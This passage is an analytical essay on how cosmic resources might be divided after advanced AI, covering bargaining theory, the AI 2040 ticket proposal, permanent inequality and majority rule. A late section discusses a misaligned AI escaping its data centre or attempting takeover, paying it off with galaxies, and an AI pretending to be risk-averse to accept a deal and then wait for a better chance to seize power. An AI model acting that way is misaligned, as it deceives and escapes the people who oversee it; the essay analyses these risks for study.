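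The Artemis Accords, which eight countries signed in 2020, support the American position that extracting resources isn't in itself a claim to territory. They also provide for "safety zones" around operations on the Moon, which critics fear could become territorial claims in practice. More than 50 countries had signed by mid-2025, but China and Russia had not, and were planning their own lunar base. Forethought mentions the accords as one model for restricting claims on space resources, alongside outright bans and rules that require many countries to approve a claim. The accords aren't legally binding. The Outer Space Treaty is, but a party can leave it on one year's notice, which is a short delay for a country preparing to send probes on a journey of millions of years.

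## Who takes part, with what starting shares, and when

A country that can leave a treaty and launch its own probes will demand better terms than one that can't, because its disagreement point (what it could expect without a deal) is higher. Suppose two parties with linear preferences divide 100 galaxies by the Nash rule, which gives each its disagreement point plus half of whatever the deal saves. If a war would leave each with 40 galaxies, the deal saves 20, so each gets 50. But if one first builds a larger fleet, so that a war would leave it with 60 and the other with 20, the same rule gives them 70 and 30, even though neither side's values have changed.

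A party can also gain by making its rival's fallback worse. If the stronger side could expect 60 galaxies from a war and leave the other with none, the split would be 80–20. So parties that expect a bargain have reason to weaken one another beforehand, as well as strengthen themselves.

### Tickets to the universe

The epilogue and space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contain the most detailed proposal so far for who should get what. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog essay by someone who helped write the scenario, the team kept this material out of the main text because auctions for galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

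In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Other countries join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. So two governments settle most of the terms, even though the eventual division of space is meant to benefit everyone.

Each person receives a ticket worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. People can sell their tickets for assets on Earth, and the epilogue accepts that some will buy up other people's galaxies. One option in the supplement is to make everyone wait before they can sell, though it describes this as somewhat paternalistic. Another is to hand out a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. One idea in the epilogue is to give 10 percent of resources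 to people who behaved altruistically. The rules ban slavery and torture, and settlers may not seize resources that belong to others.

One member of the team, replying to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, said they wanted to show what a solution might look like, but that in practice people should mostly let AI systems work out the answer by then. The team member also conceded that AI may not become philosophically competent enough by default, and that making it so could be very difficult.

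Another commenter doubted that many people would sell their tickets, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority. Rough arithmetic supports this. The $15.1 trillion that the world's billionaires hold comes to $1,510 for each of ten billion people. If their wealth grew 200-fold, roughly the growth *AI 2040* forecasts for the average person's wealth in the 2030s, they could offer everyone $302,000. But by 2035 in the scenario, each person receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year, so the billionaires' offer for a person's two galaxies would equal about ten weeks of dividends.

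The result could still be very unequal. If only one person in ten sold their share, the billionaires could pay each seller $3 million. The billionaires, who number fewer than 3,800, would then own a tenth of the reachable universe, or more than 500,000 galaxies each, while nearly everyone else would have two or none.

### The dispute over permanent inequality

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to this. Its author would be grateful for the scenario's future, which they consider better than at least 95 percent of the futures they expect, but doesn't think anyone should call a permanent underclass acceptable just because its members are rich by today's standards.

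The main argument is that people with more galaxies could live longer as well as more luxuriously. A mind needs energy to run, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The poorer person would die far sooner because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

A human brain uses about 20 watts. If an equal share is a hundred billion stars like the Sun, and someone could capture and store all the energy those stars ever give off, one share would run a brain for around 10^46 years. A thousand shares would run it for 10^49 years. Whether this gap is a terrible injustice depends on whether the extra years are worth as much as the earlier ones. Someone who values every year equally would lose nearly all the value of the longer life by getting one share instead of a thousand, but someone who wants to live only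 a trillion years would lose nothing.

The essay proposes making the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell, mortgage or lease them. The law already forbids people to sell their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The essay compares tradable shares to the vouchers that gave ordinary Russians stakes in state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

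A complete ban on sales, though, would prevent swaps between people who care about Earth and people who care about distant galaxies, and altruists would lose the tenfold gain that Forethought expects them to make through trade. A narrower rule might achieve most of the ban's benefits. If each person had to keep a million stars but could sell the rest, nobody could sell themselves into poverty, and 99.999 percent of an equal share would remain open to trade. This rule would not satisfy someone who objects to inequality itself.

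Some replies to the essay go further. One reader thinks large inequalities tend to grow, because rich people can pay for laws that favour them or simply take what they want. On this view, a guaranteed minimum is safe only while its owners have enough power to defend it. Another questions the assumption, shared by the essay and the scenario, that large-scale redistribution will remain politically impossible. People often defend inequality as a reward for work and talent, or hope to become rich themselves, and neither attitude would make much sense once AI did all the work. That seems plausible, but by then the people who would have to pay may no longer need voters' support.

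The essay is also sceptical about rewarding altruists. People who fear permanent poverty will probably try to accumulate wealth instead, and those who do seek the reward will learn to look altruistic to whoever grants it.

### Shares by person, by wealth or by power

Equal shares are the easiest to explain. In a short story on the website of MacAskill's book What We Owe the Future, a campaigner persuades the world to deliberate before anyone settles space. People agree to leave alone every galaxy with at least a 1 percent chance of developing advanced life, about a third of the total, and to divide the rest equally among the twelve billion people on Earth. Using Ord's total of 20 billion, each person would get about 1.1 galaxies.

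The choice of rule would greatly change the United States' share. The country has about 4 percent of the world's people, so equal shares per person would give Americans some 800 million galaxies. It has roughly a third of the world's private wealth, so shares by wealth would give them nearly 7 billion. Shares by launch capacity might give them about 19.8 billion, or 99 percent of the total. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), the speakers discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around that share of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

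Division by wealth might come about without anyone choosing it. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that inequality will grow without limit if machines replace all human labour, property stays secure and governments redistribute little. The most patient investors would then end up owning galaxies. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi agrees that this follows from the assumptions but finds some of them absurd, especially the unstated ones. For example, if AI systems could own property, they would probably be the best investors, and humans might soon own very little.

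If states don't agree on another arrangement, they will most likely end up with division by power. In *Two commons, one pattern*, Wood (2026) compares space to the oceans and argues that places belonging to everyone tend in practice to go to whoever first arrives with the means to use them. On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed the right of American citizens to settle the solar system under American law. The proclamation came with no new money or programmes (*Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, 2026), but it shows the starting position one government would like to have.

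A country with a lead in rockets doesn't necessarily get a matching share of the galaxies, because rivals with weaker rockets can still disrupt its launches. The podcast discusses jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Suppose the United States could expect 90 percent of space without a deal and China nothing. If both had linear preferences, the Nash rule would give the United States 95 percent and China 5 percent. If China could cut the American no-deal share to 50 percent by threatening launch sites, the split would become 75 percent to 25 percent, even though China still couldn't launch anything itself.

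Whoever controls the solar system's resources may also end up controlling more distant ones. Forethought points out that the solar system offers perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a country or company that seized it first could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever owns a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar panels orbiting the Sun, will control the future, because nothing on Earth could compete with it. A treaty that divided the galaxies equally but left the solar system open to the first comer might therefore not last long enough to affect who gets the galaxies.

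Negotiators could combine several rules for setting starting shares. Realtid's *Rymdgruvorna har inte startat* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a plan for taxing companies that mine the Moon or asteroids. Part of the revenue would go to every country according to its population, level of development and contribution to the space sector. Companies would pay only after recovering their costs, and paying wouldn't give them ownership of what they mined. No company is mining an asteroid yet, so the plan would place relatively little burden on anyone today. A similar formula for galaxies would give powerful states a reason to sign without giving them everything, though they would argue at length about how to weight each factor.

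### Why the date matters

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to strike a bargain early. Many people have both satiable and linear wants, and the satiable ones matter most to them while they are fairly poor. Someone who badly wants a secure and comfortable life may happily give up a claim on distant galaxies to get it. Once they are rich, they already have that life, so only an offer of more galaxies would persuade them to trade.

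Suppose a person's utility is

U = 100(1 − 1/x) + 10y,

where x is their ordinary wealth, starting at 1, and y is the number of galaxies they own. Two galaxies are worth 20 points to them. At the start, they would gain 20 points if their wealth rose by a quarter, so they would sell both galaxies for anything more than that. Once they are five times richer, no amount of ordinary wealth can add as much as 20 points, and they won't sell at any price.

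Anyone who wants galaxies, whether altruists or a cult, could therefore buy them for little in an early deal. The sellers might bitterly regret it once they are richer, as many Russians presumably regretted selling their vouchers. So the argument for bargaining early is also an argument for the waiting period in the supplement. Early bargaining and a waiting period are compatible if the agreement guarantees everyone a comfortable life and a share of space, and people can't sell that share until they have lived comfortably for a while.

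States have a different reason to hurry, because a state that grows more slowly than its rival may get a smaller share the longer it waits. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. Over ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow about ninefold. If the two economies began at the same size, each country's chance of winning a war was proportional to the size of its economy, and a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, the Nash rule would give them equal shares at first. America's share would rise to 63 percent after three years and 82 percent after ten.

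China would want to sign at once, and the United States would do better to wait unless it feared that China would attack first. In the scenario, the two countries avoid this problem by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. A bargain on space might need a similar limit on growth on Earth while talks continue.

Waiting a very long time is also risky. *Introducing Plan A* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after its parties had fallen out over Ukraine. It also estimates that about 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips would escape inspection, and that a country hiding them would need somewhat more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. If that's right, the parties have longer than the one month of MacAskill's convention but far less than the 10,000 years of a long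 reflection, at least until they can rely on something other than each other's promises.

### Concentrated power and majority rule

If nobody in the negotiations holds a particular view, no galaxies will go to it unless a participant gives it some out of generosity. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a view. If ten people chosen at random control the future, the chance that at least one of them holds it is only 1 percent. With a thousand people the chance is 63 percent, and with ten thousand it is more than 99.9 percent. For a view held by one person in a million, about three million people would have to share power for a 95 percent chance that at least one of them holds it.

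Those who seize power are also not a random sample. *AI 2040* expects that if the race continues and companies succeed in aligning their AI, a tiny group, or possibly one person, will control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Members of such a group would probably know one another and have similar opinions. Moral trade can let a minority with a small share of power get a large share of what it wants, but a minority with no power has nothing to trade. Spreading power can also help people fund shared goods, if they can coordinate.

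Even when votes are spread widely, a majority can forbid what a minority values most. Suppose 90 out of 100 people find some strange kind of digital mind slightly distasteful, and would each gain 1 unit of value from banning it everywhere. The other ten would each lose 100. The ban passes 90 to 10, even though the minority loses 1,000 units and the majority gains only 90. If people could trade votes, the ten could persuade 41 of their opponents to switch sides by offering each a little more than 1 unit. But a market in votes would also let rich people buy laws.

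The parties could instead give owners the right to do as they like in their own galaxies, with a short list of exceptions that only a very large majority could extend. This would protect strange minds from people who find them distasteful, but it would also protect any cruel practice that the first negotiators forgot to forbid.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about ordinary politics. They defend market economies under democratic government as the best way to handle the far future, even after transformative AI and the settlement of space. In their view, writers who fear that small errors will become permanent underestimate how liberal institutions have helped societies survive crises that people expected to ruin them. Voters can indeed correct mistakes, but democracies made those corrections while governments depended on their citizens' work and taxes,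 and before anyone could escape later votes by moving far into space.

### Whether AI systems should be parties

In *AI 2040*, AI systems mostly serve as advisers and guards. By about 2040 they have the final say over nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make policy. But *Introducing Plan A* says that if an AI escaped from its data centre, or nearly did, people should be prepared to trade with it as a party to a deal instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

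MacAskill argued in 2026 for making deals with risk-averse AI systems. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, has a 20 percent chance of seizing all 20 billion reachable galaxies and will get nothing if it fails. If its utility is linear in the number of galaxies, people would have to promise it more than 4 billion to persuade it not to try. If its utility grows with the square root of the number of galaxies, 800 million would be enough. If its utility is ln(1 + g), where g is the number of galaxies, it would settle for about 114. In that last case, people would give up less than a hundred-millionth of the galaxies to remove a 20 percent chance of losing them all.

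The number of galaxies an AI would want in a deal depends on its chance of success as well as its attitude to risk. With a 90 percent chance of winning, the same AI with logarithmic utility would want about 1.9 billion galaxies. So people should make such offers while AI systems are still unlikely to succeed, though developers may feel the least need to make them then.

The AI also has to believe the offer. Once people had built a safer successor, they would no longer need the original AI's cooperation and could break their promise. A developer controls almost everything its AI sees, so the AI can't easily distinguish a real offer from a test. The developer can also retrain or delete the AI, and the AI can't sue to enforce the deal. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, with humans as the side that can't bind itself.

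Some legal scholars use game theory to argue that current law traps humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other first. As a partial remedy, they propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI with something to lose would have more reason to avoid conflict. Small payments that developers make now, through an independent trustee, might also give later AI systems some evidence that people keep such promises. But a court could hardly enforce a promise of 114 galaxies, because the promise would have to last longer than any government ever has.

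An AI with linear preferences could also exploit such a deal by pretending to be averse to risk, accepting the offer and waiting for a better chance to take over. Developers could guard against this by paying for things they can check, such as evidence of hidden goals in other systems. They could also try to train AI to be averse to risk, but an AI that avoids risk with small sums in training may not do so when billions of galaxies are at stake. And if AI systems can own property and invest better than people, a small payment could grow until its owners had most of the world's capital, so the worry in *Dos Capital* applies.

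By the earlier test, giving an AI a share usually isn't a ransom, though it may look like one. An AI that wants galaxies for its own purposes would want them even if humans had never existed, so it is competing for them rather than creating a danger to win concessions. The exception is an AI that plots a takeover only because it has learned that people reward such plots.

All of this treats AI systems as parties because they might be dangerous. If some of them can suffer or flourish, they may deserve a share even if they are harmless, but a bargain based on fallback positions would give harmless systems nothing. Equal shares would be hard to apply because an AI can copy itself. If ten billion humans had one share each and an AI made 90 billion copies with one share each, the copies would have 90 percent of everything. A reader of the *Contra* essay had the same worry about people who clone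 themselves. Its author suggested counting a person and their clones as one, which would work for exact copies but less well for copies that had lived separate lives for a thousand years, or for someone who raised a million children to share their views.

### Parties beyond Earth

Beings other than humans and their AI systems may also have a claim to cosmic resources. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that a "cosmic host" of far more powerful beings may already exist, such as alien superintelligences or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it. These beings may have preferences about how newcomers behave, or agreements among themselves, and Bostrom thinks we should want any superintelligence we build to respect them. Nobody has observed such beings or knows what they want, so the argument supports humility more than any particular division of space. It does count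 against using the whole reachable universe as soon as humans have agreed among themselves.

The story on the *What We Owe the Future* website also provides for aliens who don't exist yet. If people left alone a third of 20 billion galaxies, and each had at least a 1 percent chance of developing advanced life, they should expect such life to appear in at least 67 million of them. At exactly 1 percent, they would be giving up a hundred galaxies for every one in which it appeared. They could probably protect the same civilisations while giving up much less by settling those galaxies sparsely and leaving any promising planets alone, if they trusted the settlers to move aside when another civilisation emerged.
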